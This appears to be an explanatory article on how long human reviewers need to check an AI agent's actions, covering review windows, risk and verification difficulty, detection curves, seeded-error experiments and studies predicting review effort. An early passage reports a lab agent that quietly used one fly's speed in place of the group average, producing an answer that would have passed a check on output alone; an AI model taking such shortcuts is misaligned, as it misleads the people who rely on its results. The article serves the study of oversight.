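# Matching human review time to how hard an AI agent's actions are to check

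## What a review window is and three ways to set its length

An AI agent is a software system that takes a goal from a person, works out steps toward it and carries them out with tools such as a command line, a database connection or an email account. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer by Passi and Singh that the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026, describes two parts of an agent: a large language model that interprets the goal and drafts a plan, and an "action layer" that executes the plan in whatever systems it can reach. An *agent action* is one thing the agent does or proposes that has an effect, such as running a command, merging code or making a payment.

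Agents misread requests, lose track of context and mishandle unusual cases, so organisations ask people to check some of what they do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approving every action as impossible once agents carry out long chains of them, and asks for human decisions at defined points instead. A *review window* is the clock time a person has to approve, reject or undo an action before it takes effect or becomes final. Someone has to set its length. A short window may close before anyone could have found a fault, while a long one delays the agent and everybody who depends on its work.

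### Where in the work a person can check

Passi and Singh divide oversight into three practices by when it happens. *Steering* happens before the agent starts, when a person limits which folders and services it may access, sets a budget, goes over the plan and supplies context. *Real-time monitoring* means watching the agent run and stepping in, often at points where it needs approval to continue. *Post-hoc auditing* means checking the output and logs afterwards to determine whether the agent did the job properly.

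The primer draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where one case shows why an audit may have to check more than the output. The laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The accepted procedure is to average each fly's speeds and then average across flies. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within tolerance and would have passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

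Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, arrived at a similar scheme from interviews with 17 software developers. They divide the early work into settings that restrict the agent, such as a list of files it may never delete, and planning done jointly with it. The developers rarely watched agents in real time and talked most about reviewing the results. The paper is weak independent support for the primer because Passi co-wrote both. Twelve of the 17 developers also worked for the same company as the interviewers, and the interviews date from summer 2025.

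All these practices are timed relative to the agent's run. A review window depends instead on when the agent's action takes *effect*, which can be well after the run ends. When an agent submits a code change for review, its run is over and the reviewer is, in Passi and Singh's terms, auditing, even though the change has not yet reached the live product. A person can check at four points relative to the effect.

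A check can come before an action runs, with the agent asking for approval and holding the action until someone answers. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a setting that determines whether Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks before an action. On several plans, the default is now an automatic mode in which a classifier screens commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends suspending only the steps that need the held action's output and letting the others continue.

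A check can also come during a delay, when an action will go ahead after a timer runs out unless someone stops it. *Deployments and environments*, from the code-hosting service GitHub, describes both arrangements for deployments, the step that puts new code into use. One setting holds a job until a named reviewer approves it, and another makes the job wait. Ordinary features can serve as delays too. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, dry runs and recycle bins where the task allows. A deleted file can still be restored while it is in the recycle bin, which leaves time to review the deletion.

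A reviewer can also check while the agent works, by reading its log as it grows and pausing the agent when something looks off. Or she can check afterwards, which is most useful when she can still undo what the agent did. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls it "notification rather than control" when an agent does something irreversible and only then asks.

According to the same work, what a reviewer can see depends on where the window is placed. A person approving a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value in a command the agent has not written yet. Reading the full record makes it possible to catch the error, but the record may be long. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to identify which two birthplaces of American presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take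 about half an hour to read at an ordinary pace.

### The window, the wait and the reading

Suppose an agent opens a *pull request* at 10 a.m. on Monday. This is a proposed code change that someone reviews before it is merged into the main code. No one looks at it until 10 a.m. on Tuesday, when a reviewer picks it up. Under the team's rule, she then has one hour before the change merges automatically. She reads for three minutes, leaves a short comment and goes to a meeting. She returns just before 11, reads for one more minute and approves the change.

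The change sat in the queue for a day before anyone looked at it; this was the *waiting time*. The review window was an hour. The reviewer spent four minutes checking the change, which was the *review time*, and she could have caught an error only during those four minutes. A two-hour window would have made a difference only if she had spent longer checking.

It also matters when the clock starts. If the team's hour had started when the agent submitted the change, time spent waiting for a reviewer would have counted against it, and the window would have closed at eleven on Monday before anyone had looked. Very long windows make this less likely. According to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, a job that needs approval can wait 30 days before it fails automatically.

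Published figures on "review time" mostly describe elapsed time. *PR Review Time* in Apache DevLake, an open-source dashboard for software teams, runs from the first comment on a pull request to the merge, which would be 57 minutes for the change above. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 196,212 pull requests at one software company, separates coding time, pickup time (from opening to first human review) and "review lead" (from that first review to merge or closure). The review lead here would also be 57 minutes. *Group versus Individual Review Requests* (2026), a study of the Firefox browser project, measures "time-to-accept" from the first request for review, so the same change would have a time of 25 hours, even though reading it took four minutes.

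Meta's code-review team (2022) tracked "Time In Review", the time a change spends waiting for reviewers to act, and wanted to reduce it. The team worried that pressure for speed would teach people to approve changes without reading them, so it separately tracked "Eyeball Time", the total time reviewers spent looking at a change. A rise in careless approvals should appear as a fall in Eyeball Time. Eyeball Time is much closer to review time as defined here, though a person can look at a change without paying attention to it.

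The time a pull request takes to merge shows little by itself about how carefully anyone reviewed it. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that, in a curated set of pull requests by agents, 57.7% of those that merged did so within six minutes of creation. Merged requests that drew at least one review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. Six minutes is enough for a person to read a small change carefully, but a bot could also have merged the change without anyone opening it, and the records do not show which happened. The study therefore uses the term "resolution latency" instead of "decision time".

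### Three rules for the length

The *fixed rule* gives every action the same window. With GitHub's wait timer, an administrator chooses an environment (a destination such as the live website) and sets a whole number of minutes from 1 to 43,200 (30 days). Every job bound for that environment waits that long, so a corrected spelling mistake waits as long as a new payment system. A team also follows the fixed rule if it gives itself one working day to object to any change from an agent.

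Under the *risk rule*, the length of the review window depends on how much harm an action could do and how hard that harm would be to reverse. The rule usually sorts actions into *risk tiers*, each with one review rule, an approach that recurs in official guidance. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a simple version with three tiers. Low-risk reading of data proceeds and is logged. Medium-risk operations must pass checks on a server. Messages to outsiders, permission changes, payments, deletions and deployments need fresh approval from the owner. This scheme determines who or what checks each action, so using it to set review time requires adding a window length to each tier, perhaps none for data reads and a day for payments.

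The *difficulty rule* bases the window on *verification difficulty*, written τ (the Greek letter tau), which is the review time a qualified person needs to catch about 63% of the errors in a given kind of action. The percentage comes from the simplest form of the *detection curve*, which relates review time to the chance that a reviewer catches an error that is present. In the most basic version of the rule, an action with twice the τ gets twice the review time. The window must be long enough for that review and anything else the reviewer has to do in the meantime.

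### Why risk and difficulty are different things

The risk rule and the difficulty rule differ because dangerous actions are not always hard to check. Guidance sometimes mentions risk and difficulty together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* tells organisations that deploy agents to match human intervention to the "risk, reversibility, and complexity of each action". Complexity is close to difficulty of checking, but not identical to it.

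*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes these properties in its list of eleven characteristics of a delegated task. Criticality is how severe the consequences of failure are, and reversibility is how far the effects can be undone. Complexity is how hard the task is to do, while verifiability is how hard and costly it is to validate the outcome. Mathematical proofs are one of the paper's examples of high verifiability. A proof written for a computer to check may take months to find but seconds to confirm.

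An agent might propose to delete the table "customer_orders" from a company's live database. Tomašev and colleagues give the deletion of a database as an example of an irreversible act, and a mistake here could lose the company its order history, or at least everything since the last backup. But the reviewer has only one line to read, and she needs to find out whether this is the table somebody meant to delete and whether anything still uses it. If the company keeps a list of what reads from each table, she can finish in a couple of minutes.

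The agent might instead edit a formula in a monthly sales report. The old formula averaged all orders, while the new one averages the orders within each shop and then averages the shops. Both run without errors and produce believable figures, which are nearly equal if the shops are of similar size. To tell which is right, the reviewer has to learn what the finance department means by "average order value", rebuild the figure for a month or two and look for shops where the methods differ. That could take most of an afternoon. A wrong figure in an internal report usually does little harm if someone corrects it the next month, though it would do much more if a manager had closed a shop because of it.

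Passi and Singh report a real problem of the same sort from their laboratory. One task was to label each moment of a fly's walk according to whether a leg was planted or swinging. The programming language Python counts from zero, while MATLAB counts from one. An agent that moves data between them without allowing for this shifts every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the plot looks reasonable, even though each label may be attached to the wrong moment.

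Four ordinary jobs for a coding agent, labelled A to D for later use, spread out along both scales.

In Action A, the agent changes one setting in a configuration file, such as how long a web server waits for a reply. The reviewer sees a single line, and the old value is easy to restore.

Action B is a dependency upgrade. Most programs rely on libraries that other people wrote, and the agent updates one of these libraries to a newer version. The pull request may contain little more than a new version number, while the code that changed is in somebody else's project.

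Action C is a database migration, in which a script changes the structure of a database and rewrites the existing records to fit, for example by splitting one name field into two. If the script is wrong and customers have placed orders since it ran, restoring the backup erases those orders.

Action D is a rewrite of parallel code, in which several parts of a program work on shared data at the same time. A mistake may surface only when two parts access the same record in a particular order, so the code can pass its tests all week and still be wrong.

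A fixed rule gives all four the same window. A risk rule would probably give the longest window to the migration, because a mistake there can destroy records. A difficulty rule would probably give it to the parallel rewrite, even if the program only resizes photographs and a mistake would do little harm.

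## How many errors extra review time catches

To decide whether the parallel rewrite (Action D) deserves twenty minutes of a reviewer's attention or two hours, a team needs to know how many more errors she would catch in the longer review. The detection curve answers this for one kind of action. If D(t) is the chance of catching an error in t minutes of review, the simplest form of the curve is

D(t) = 1 − exp(−t/τ).

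The term exp(−t/τ) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power −t/τ. It is the chance that she still hasn't found the error after t minutes. Verification difficulty, τ, is also measured in minutes. When t equals τ, the exponent is −1 for any action, so the chance that she has found the error is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, the figure used in the definition of τ.

The formula comes from research on how people search for a target in a picture. Kee (2017), in *Survey of Visual Search Performance Models to Evaluate Accuracy and Speed*, credits it to Krendel and Wodinsky, who in 1960 treated a search as a series of separate glimpses, each with the same chance of finding the target. Each minute of review can be treated as a glimpse. If a reviewer has a 10% chance each minute of noticing an error she has not yet noticed, the chance that she still misses it after ten minutes is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so she catches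 it about 65% of the time. Her τ is about 9.5 minutes.

Each extra minute of review catches fewer errors than the last, because a reviewer finds the same share of the remaining errors each minute. If actions with a τ of 20 minutes contain 100 errors, the first 20 minutes spent on each action catch 63 of them, the next 20 catch 23 more (86% in total, at 2τ), and a third 20 catch only 9. But when a reviewer has barely started on a hard action, doubling her time nearly doubles the number of errors she catches, from about 10 of the 100 at two minutes to about 18 at four.

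A constant chance of finding an error per glimpse is a reasonable assumption if the searcher looks around at random and may return to places she has already checked. If she works through a file once from top to bottom, her chance of having found a given error rises in a straight line until she reaches the end. Kee describes an intermediate model in which people mean to search in order but forget where they have been. Drury and Chi tested the random and orderly models in 1995 with ten people looking for faults on printed circuit boards, and the results supported both. According to Kee, both models reproduce search times well, though neither fully matches how people's eyes move. Reviewing code also takes reasoning that spotting a bad solder joint does not, so for agent actions the exponential curve is a convenient assumption that a team should check against its own data.

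### Errors that more time does not reveal

The simplest formula climbs towards 100%, which is too optimistic. A reviewer who has never learned what the finance department means by "average order value" can look at the sales-report formula all day without seeing that it is wrong. Adding a ceiling, c, allows for errors like this:

D(t) = c × (1 − exp(−t/τ)).

If c is 0.75, this reviewer misses a quarter of the errors however long she spends. She needs time τ to catch 63% of the errors she can recognise.

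Extra viewing time helps radiologists find more cancers, but only up to a point. Oestmann, Greene and colleagues (1988), in *Lung lesions*, showed four observers chest X-rays of 40 patients with obvious cancers, 40 with subtle ones and 40 healthy people. When the observers had a quarter of a second, they detected 70% of the obvious cancers and 30% of the subtle ones, with the false-alarm rate held at 20%. With unlimited time, they detected 98% and 74%. More time would not have helped these observers find the other 26% of subtle cancers, even though those were visible enough for the researchers to include.

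Radiologists in an eye-tracking study of lung CT scans missed some nodules because they never looked near them, and others because they looked near them but did not recognise them. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the radiologists spent an average of three minutes and 16 seconds on a scan and searched about 27% of the lung tissue. Depending on the reader, their gaze came near 86 to 143 of the 157 nodules. One reader recognised only 47 of the 100 nodules in the area she had searched, while another recognised 103 of 124. More time would help with nodules that a reader never looked near, but it is much less clear that it would help with the 53 that the first of these readers looked near and did not recognise.

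People overseeing coding agents miss errors in this second way too. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 71 attempts at tasks in which the agent's code contained a silent defect. In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, treating approved, refunded and cancelled amounts differently, and it mishandled the refunds. Participants recognised the defect in 30 of the 71 attempts but failed to fix it in four of those 30. Some had evidence of the defect in front of them and still did not recognise it. More review time would do little for them unless they used it to run a different check.

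### Inspection rates for code that people wrote

Software engineers have studied review speed for decades, usually measuring it in lines of code per hour. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, by developers using the Personal Software Process. Each developer logs her own time and defects, and reviews her own design and code before testing. Testing then finds defects the review missed, so the researchers could estimate what share the review caught. Review rate affected that share even after they allowed for developer ability and other differences. At 200 lines an hour or slower, developers found nearly two-thirds of the defects in design reviews and more than half of those in code reviews.

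Those figures give a rough estimate of τ. If an hour spent reviewing a 200-line program catches half the defects, the simplest curve puts τ at about 87 minutes, and a second hour would raise the share caught to 75%. The estimate is rough because the group includes reviews slower than 200 lines an hour and because people checking their own code already know what they meant to write. τ also depends on the reviewer. *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality* (Paulk, 2005) found that programmer ability affected quality but that years of experience, a common stand-in for ability, did not, so a team cannot estimate a reviewer's τ from her job title.

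The best-known limits on code review come from Smart Bear Software, which sells review software. It collected data on 2,500 reviews by 50 developers at Cisco over ten months, finishing in May 2006. Its article in CM Crossroads recommends reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at once, at under 500 lines an hour, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. The time limit is partly arithmetic, since reviewing 400 lines at 400 lines an hour takes an hour. The article also says that concentration drops after 60 to 90 minutes of any demanding task, but it gives no measurements of tired reviewers.

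These limits rest on "defect density", the number of defects found per thousand lines. Nobody knew how many defects there were to find. Conley, a blogger who went through the company's longer report, quotes its finding that density was below average in 87% of reviews faster than 450 lines an hour. But in the same data, reviewers found about 15 defects an hour more or less regardless of circumstances. If that rate is constant, density has to fall as speed rises, from 37.5 defects per thousand lines at 400 lines an hour to about 19 at 800. Fast reviews would then fall below average almost automatically. Faster reviewers may well have missed more defects per line, but this arithmetic gives no reason to treat 450 lines an hour as a threshold. Conley also found the constant rate hard to believe, since it should depend on the quality of the code and the reviewer's experience.

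A low defect count is hard to interpret because it can mean that the code had few defects or that the reviewers missed them. In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, the author had annotated the code beforehand, and reviewers found barely any defects in it. Either the authors had caught their own mistakes while annotating, or the reviewers had checked only what the notes pointed out. Smart Bear read a sample of 300 of these reviews and decided that the reviewers had been paying attention.

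*Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters* (Shull and Seaman, 2008) gathered records of 2,529 NASA inspections from 81 projects and tested the agency's recommended number of pages per hour, with mixed results. Before 1995, inspections at the recommended pace found 15.6 defects on average, compared with 7.4 for the rest. From 1995 onwards, the averages were 4.4 and 4.1, a difference that could easily be chance, though only 23 of these later inspections kept to the recommended pace. Over the whole set, inspections at that pace found more defects per page but fewer per hour of effort, as one would expect with diminishing returns.

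### Code that agents wrote

All of these rates come from people reviewing other people's work at least 17 years ago. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) is relevant to whether they hold for agents but doesn't settle it. Human reviewers in that study exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. That suggests more work per change, but rounds don't measure time, and the extra ones could come from more faults or more confusion.

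*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used eye tracking and injected faults. Practitioners reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each, with up to ten minutes per file. Selected segments were labelled as written by an AI tool in one condition and left unlabelled in the other. Reviewers spent longer on the labelled code but did not scrutinise it any differently. Because the code was the same in both conditions, the experiment measures how people review code they believe an AI wrote, and cannot show whether agents make errors that are harder to see. Even a reviewer who used the full ten minutes would be going at about 462 lines an hour, more than twice the rate that Kemerer and Paulk found effective.

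*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that a new display helped people find an agent's errors sooner but did not meaningfully improve their final accuracy. To test the old rates directly, researchers could give reviewers, say, 10 or 30 minutes to check the same agent-written changes and count the errors caught in each case.

### Checking AI output against the clock

Experiments outside software have varied the time people get to check an AI's answer. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked without AI, then at least two weeks later saw the same images with an AI's estimate beside them. In each round they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

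The researchers scored reliance on the AI from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting its answer). An expert who first said 20%, saw an AI estimate of 40% and then answered 30% would score 0.5. Average reliance was modestly higher with the countdown (0.54) than without it (0.48). Relying on the AI does no harm when it is right, and the experts were more accurate with the AI than without it.

Experts who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after wrong advice in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, about 7% each. Their wrong answers were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With only 19 cases in each group, this difference is at most weak evidence that the countdown makes errors larger. Earlier findings on time limits are mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which short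 limits made people stick more closely to an AI's first answer, and a study of shoppers' price judgements in which short limits had no such effect.

Showing reviewers a countdown may make them finish sooner than the limit requires, leaving much of the review time unused. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) had 302 crowdworkers judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was wrong half the time. In one condition, participants earned a bonus for a correct answer only if they gave it within 30 seconds. People in the other conditions took about 30 seconds on average, so the limit should have had little effect on the typical participant. But with the timer on screen, people finished in about 20 seconds, relied more on the AI, and were slightly less accurate. One participant admitted to just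 going with the AI's decision on the timed cases.

In another condition, Haduong and Smith deducted money for wrong answers. Participants then spent 40% longer on their first judgement, but their accuracy changed little. Unaided people get about 55% right on this task, barely better than guessing, so it was probably too hard for extra time to help much.

### Why slow reviews can look worse

Most records of review time come from ordinary work, in which reviewers slow down when something is hard. Suppose a team spends ten minutes on each simple change, with a τ of 5 minutes, and half an hour on each tangled one, with a τ of 60 minutes. By the simplest formula, it catches 86% of the errors in the simple changes and 39% of those in the tangled ones. Another half hour on each tangled change would raise the catch to 63%, but a manager who sees that longer reviews catch a smaller share of errors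 might conclude that reviewers should hurry. Difficulty is a *confounder* here because it affects both review time and the share of errors caught, so the correlation between them does not show what effect extra time would have.

Yee's *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume* reports a study that linked diagnostic errors to longer reading times, and describes the errors as the cause of the delay. But a difficult scan could easily cause both. Confounding can also make long reviews look more effective than they are. NASA inspections that ran over two hours found 23.6 defects on average, compared with 7.1 for shorter ones, but a meeting may run long because the document has many defects.

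*Computed tomographic colonography* compared radiologists by how long they took over bowel scans they judged normal, which leaves out time spent examining and recording polyps. Across 4,862 scans, 16% more reading time was associated with only a 1% higher detection rate. However, the average reading time was 17.4 minutes at one centre and 34.6 at the other, and the centres may have differed in other ways. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020) describes a two-year study at a London hospital in which speed appeared to matter less than other human and technical factors.

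Researchers can also adjust for difficulty statistically. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, did this for three open-source projects, adjusting for each component's size, complexity and past defects. They estimated that components with little reviewer participation had up to five additional defects after release. Counting defects after release is better than counting what reviewers found, because it includes what reviewers missed. But the researchers could adjust only for what they had measured, and a component can be hard to review for reasons that line counts and complexity scores don't capture.

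Assigning the reading speed avoids this problem. Five radiologists made major misses in 6 of 60 abdominal scans at their usual pace, and in 16 of 60 similar scans at double speed. This is much better evidence that haste causes misses, though five people is a small sample. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* relays a warning from Muroff and Berlin that many articles on reading speed rest on a few radiologists and a limited number of scans.

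### Estimating τ from two review lengths

A team can run the same kind of experiment on its own queue with *seeded errors*, known and harmless faults that it places among the actions for review. It picks one kind of action, assigns each seeded error at random to a short or a long review, and records the share that reviewers catch at each length. The arithmetic is easiest when the long review is exactly twice the short one. Call the shorter length t₁ and the two catch rates D₁ and D₂. Then, for the curve with a ceiling,

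x = D₂/D₁ − 1,  τ = −t₁/ln(x),  c = D₁/(1 − x),

where ln is the natural logarithm and x is the share of recognisable errors that reviewers still miss after the short review.

Suppose reviewers catch 45 of 100 seeded errors in ten minutes and 63 of another 100 in twenty. Then x is 63/45 − 1, or 0.4, which puts τ at 10.9 minutes and the ceiling at 75%. Forty minutes would catch about 73%, so this kind of review gains little after the first twenty minutes. If the team had assumed no ceiling, the ten-minute result would have implied a τ of 16.7 minutes and the twenty-minute result a τ of 20.1. The gap suggests that the curve is levelling off, though it could be chance.

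With numbers this small, it could well be chance. With a hundred errors at each length, the 95% confidence interval for τ is roughly 4 to 22 minutes, and a ceiling of 100% is still possible. With a thousand at each length and the same catch rates, the interval narrows to about 8 to 15 minutes. Few teams will seed two thousand errors of one kind, so most will have only a rough estimate of τ, good enough to tell a ten-minute job from a two-hour one.

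Mixing easy and hard errors causes a different mistake, which is estimating too low a ceiling. If half the errors have a τ of 5 minutes and half a τ of 80, reviewers will catch 60% in 20 minutes and 70% in 40. From those two results, the formula estimates a ceiling of 71%. Yet reviewers who worked for 160 minutes would catch 93%, because the errors that seemed invisible were only slow to find. Testing some of the seeded errors at a third, much longer review length would reveal this. The team also has to record actual review time, since a reviewer who stops after 12 minutes of a 20-minute review should be plotted at 12 minutes.

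Instead of fixing the review time, a team could let each reviewer continue until she finds the error and record how long she took. On the simplest curve, the average of those times is τ. Drury and Forsman (1996), in *Measurement of the speed accuracy operating characteristic for visual search*, compared the two methods with twelve practised people on a computer-generated search task. They found a significant difference in one of fifteen comparisons, about what chance would produce. With the second method, a team can measure a whole curve using fewer errors. However, a code reviewer would know there is an error to find, so she would probably look harder than in an ordinary review.

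## Estimating in advance how hard an action is to check

A measured τ describes a kind of action, such as dependency upgrades in one codebase, but a team has to assign review time to each action in the queue before anyone opens it. The team therefore has to predict how hard each one is to check from what it can see when the agent submits its work.

### From action types to bands

The team starts by listing the types of action its agent takes. Each type should be narrow enough that all the actions in it need the same sort of checking. "Database change" is too broad, because adding an empty column needs far less checking than rewriting every customer's name.

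Next, the team times qualified people as they check a sample of each type of action. The time it takes to do the work is a poor substitute. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives figures from GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional tasks, in which an expert needs 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review one. That ratio, 27%, would be far too high for a proof that a computer can check and could easily be too low for parallel code. The 109 minutes also show only how long graders spent, because GDPval doesn't measure what they missed. A team can avoid this problem by planting a known error in every action it times.

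The sample can be fairly small. Reviewers look for the seeded error in each action and stop at a set time limit. The team then divides the total review time, including time spent on errors nobody found, by the number of errors found. If detection follows the simplest curve, the result estimates τ. If reviewers could never recognise some of the errors, the estimate will be too high, but this at least leads to longer reviews rather than shorter ones.

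An estimate of 20 minutes based on 16 found errors has a 95% confidence interval of about 13 to 35 minutes. That interval is too wide to distinguish a 20-minute action from a 30-minute one, but it easily excludes 5 and 80 minutes. Three bands, with τ at 5, 20 and 80 minutes, are about as fine a division as a sample of this size supports.

Research on how people understand code also supports using coarse bands. *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (2025) found that models predict which code is harder to understand more reliably than they predict an absolute score. Similarly, a team can ask experienced reviewers whether a type of action it hasn't timed is harder or easier to check than types it has timed. *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (2026) defines difficulty by agreement among experts, because nobody knows which of the usual measures, such as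 response time, captures it. It also notes that about 90% of studies in a recent survey measured students, so published times are a weak guide to how long a company's own reviewers will take.

Timing also works for actions other than code, provided the team times only the checking. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models a person supervising an agent through screenshots. The person determines whether the current state is correct, looks back for the step that went wrong, explains the correction and waits while the agent redoes the work. Only the first two activities are checking, so timing the whole cycle would add repair time to τ.

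### Features visible at submission

An action's type gives a first guess at its band, and features of the particular action can move it up or down. A team might score the four example actions as follows, using illustrative sizes and bands.

| | A: one setting | B: dependency upgrade | C: database migration | D: parallel rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 1 | 2 | 60 | 150 |
| Systems to inspect | The web server | The program and an outside library | The database and every program that reads it | The program |
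| Do tests cover the likely fault? | Yes | Partly | Yes, on a copy of the data | Rarely |
| Can the reviewer see the result? | Within minutes | When the program calls the changed code | After a trial run | Only under particular timing |
| Context she may lack | Little | What changed in the library | Who still uses the old columns | Which parts share data |
| Band (τ) | 5 minutes | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 80 minutes |

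The dependency upgrade and the configuration change are similar in size, but they differ in the number of systems they involve. File types also help, because a change to documentation seldom needs the checks that a change to deployment settings does.

A written specification gives the reviewer something to compare the result with. Tests also help, but only if they cover the behaviour that might be wrong. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes 500 small substitutions in working programs, each of which contradicts the program's documentation but passes its existing tests. Using the presence of tests as a sign that an action is easy to check would have made all 500 seem easier to check than they were.

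How hard an action is to check also depends on whether the reviewer can see the result directly, and how soon. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which slow feedback makes work costlier to verify. This is an assumption rather than a measurement, but the parallel rewrite fits it well, because the reviewer has to reason about the code, whereas she could watch a new setting take effect.

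Missing context is the hardest feature to score because it depends on the reviewer. A team can at least record whether the agent's task came with a stated reason, since *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) lists missing rationale among the causes of reviewer confusion. The team can also record whether the reviewer has worked on the same files before. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023), a study at Meta, counts a candidate's earlier comments and decisions on those files as a sign of expertise.

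The person who gave the agent its task may lack context too. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that developers took an average of 14 and a half minutes on programming tasks with a language model and almost 25 without. The researchers found no obvious difference in how the two groups checked their work, although they had thought that developers who understood their solutions less well might spend the time they saved on more testing.

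### Two attempts to predict review effort

Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, tried to identify which pull requests would take the most effort to review as soon as an agent opened them. They used 33,707 agent pull requests from 2,807 popular GitHub projects in the public AIDev dataset. They measured effort as the number of reviews and comments a request received, and tried to predict which requests would be in the top fifth. The features include lines added and deleted, the number and types of files, the programming language, the agent, the length of the description and whether it contains a plan.

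The model's score is its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen high-effort request above a randomly chosen other one. Guessing scores 0.5. Trained on earlier requests and tested on later ones, the model scored 0.957, but size alone scored 0.933. On unseen projects, the full set of features scored 0.83 and size alone 0.65. Size therefore predicts effort well only on familiar projects, perhaps because what counts as a large change differs from project to project. A team without its own review history should expect results closer to those for unseen projects.

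If people reviewed only the fifth of requests that the model ranked highest, they would see 69% of the high-effort ones. The high-effort requests they would miss are a particular worry when they are small. Among requests of under 51 lines, only about 12 of the 340 in the model's top fifth (3.5%) turned out to be high-effort, compared with 0.9% when requests were ranked by size alone. Among requests of 124 to 324 lines, the figures were 50% for the full model and 33% for size alone. The researchers read through the misses and found small requests that looked safe but stalled because the agent could not handle subjective feedback.

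*Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026) also uses AIDev, but its task is harder because it includes requests written by people and predicts the number of comments and the time to merge, rather than which requests fall in the top fifth. The features are again ones that a maintainer can see at submission, such as the length of the title and description, the lines and files changed, the project's popularity and the time of day. The models explained 20% of the variation in the number of comments, with an average error of one comment, but only 12% of the variation in time to merge, with an average error of 24 hours.

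In the same study, the best model for predicting whether a project will accept a request had an AUC of 0.676, so it had some ability to tell acceptances from rejections. Its F1 of 0.958, where 1 is perfect, makes that ability look much greater than it is, because projects merged about 92% of these requests and a rule that always predicts "merged" scores 0.957.

Dao and colleagues got strong results and Pansuriya and colleagues weak ones partly because they asked different questions. A model can rank most high-effort requests near the top of a list without being able to predict whether one will draw eight comments or fifteen. The studies also used different data and features. For setting review times, the two studies together support sorting actions into bands more than predicting a number for each one, though neither study predicted how long anyone spent reviewing.

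### Comments, merge times and minutes

The minutes a reviewer spends on a change are closer to what a team needs to know than the number of comments or the time to merge. Comment counts measure discussion, which depends on the reviewer's habits and on what she found. One reviewer may study code rewritten to run in parallel for an hour, find nothing wrong and approve it without a comment, while another leaves six remarks about variable names in three minutes. Time to merge includes nights, weekends and time waiting in the queue. Researchers have rarely studied any form of review time. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) cites a survey of the field in which only 4 of 139 studies dealt with it.

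Comment counts and merge times can give opposite estimates of how hard a change is to review. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' pull requests whose descriptions clearly failed to match their code with the rest. The mismatched requests drew fewer comments (0.37 on average, against 0.64), which would make them look easier to review, but those that merged took 55.8 hours on average, against 16.0. The study's breakdown by agent, which omits three of the 115 mismatched requests that merged, gives averages that work out at about 34 hours against 13, so a few very slow requests probably exaggerate the gap. Even so, a model trained on comments and one trained on merge times would give opposite estimates of which group needs more of a reviewer's time.

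The size of a code change is only weakly correlated with how long it takes to merge. Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi (2022), in *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?*, analysed 826,259 merged code changes from 100 projects in ten programming languages, nearly all from before coding agents were common. The rank correlation was 0.26 overall and between 0.20 and 0.37 in every language, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means larger changes always take longer. In an experiment at one company, *DeputyDev* (2025) found correlations of 0.095, 0.004 and 0.052 between lines changed and code review time in the three groups.

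Waiting time can hide differences in reading time. A request that sits in a queue for 17 hours (the median time to merge in Kudrjavets and colleagues' data) takes about the same time overall whether the reading takes five minutes or fifty. The weak link between size and merge time therefore doesn't show that a reviewer can read 1,000 lines as quickly as 20. Many teams already have merge times and might use them to set or test review windows, but a model trained on them would mostly reflect how busy the reviewers were.

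The Firefox study, *Group versus Individual Review Requests*, modeled how long requests took to be accepted. The number of revisions and comments accounted for 79% of the model's explanatory power, but neither is known when a request arrives. The size of the change accounted for only 9%.

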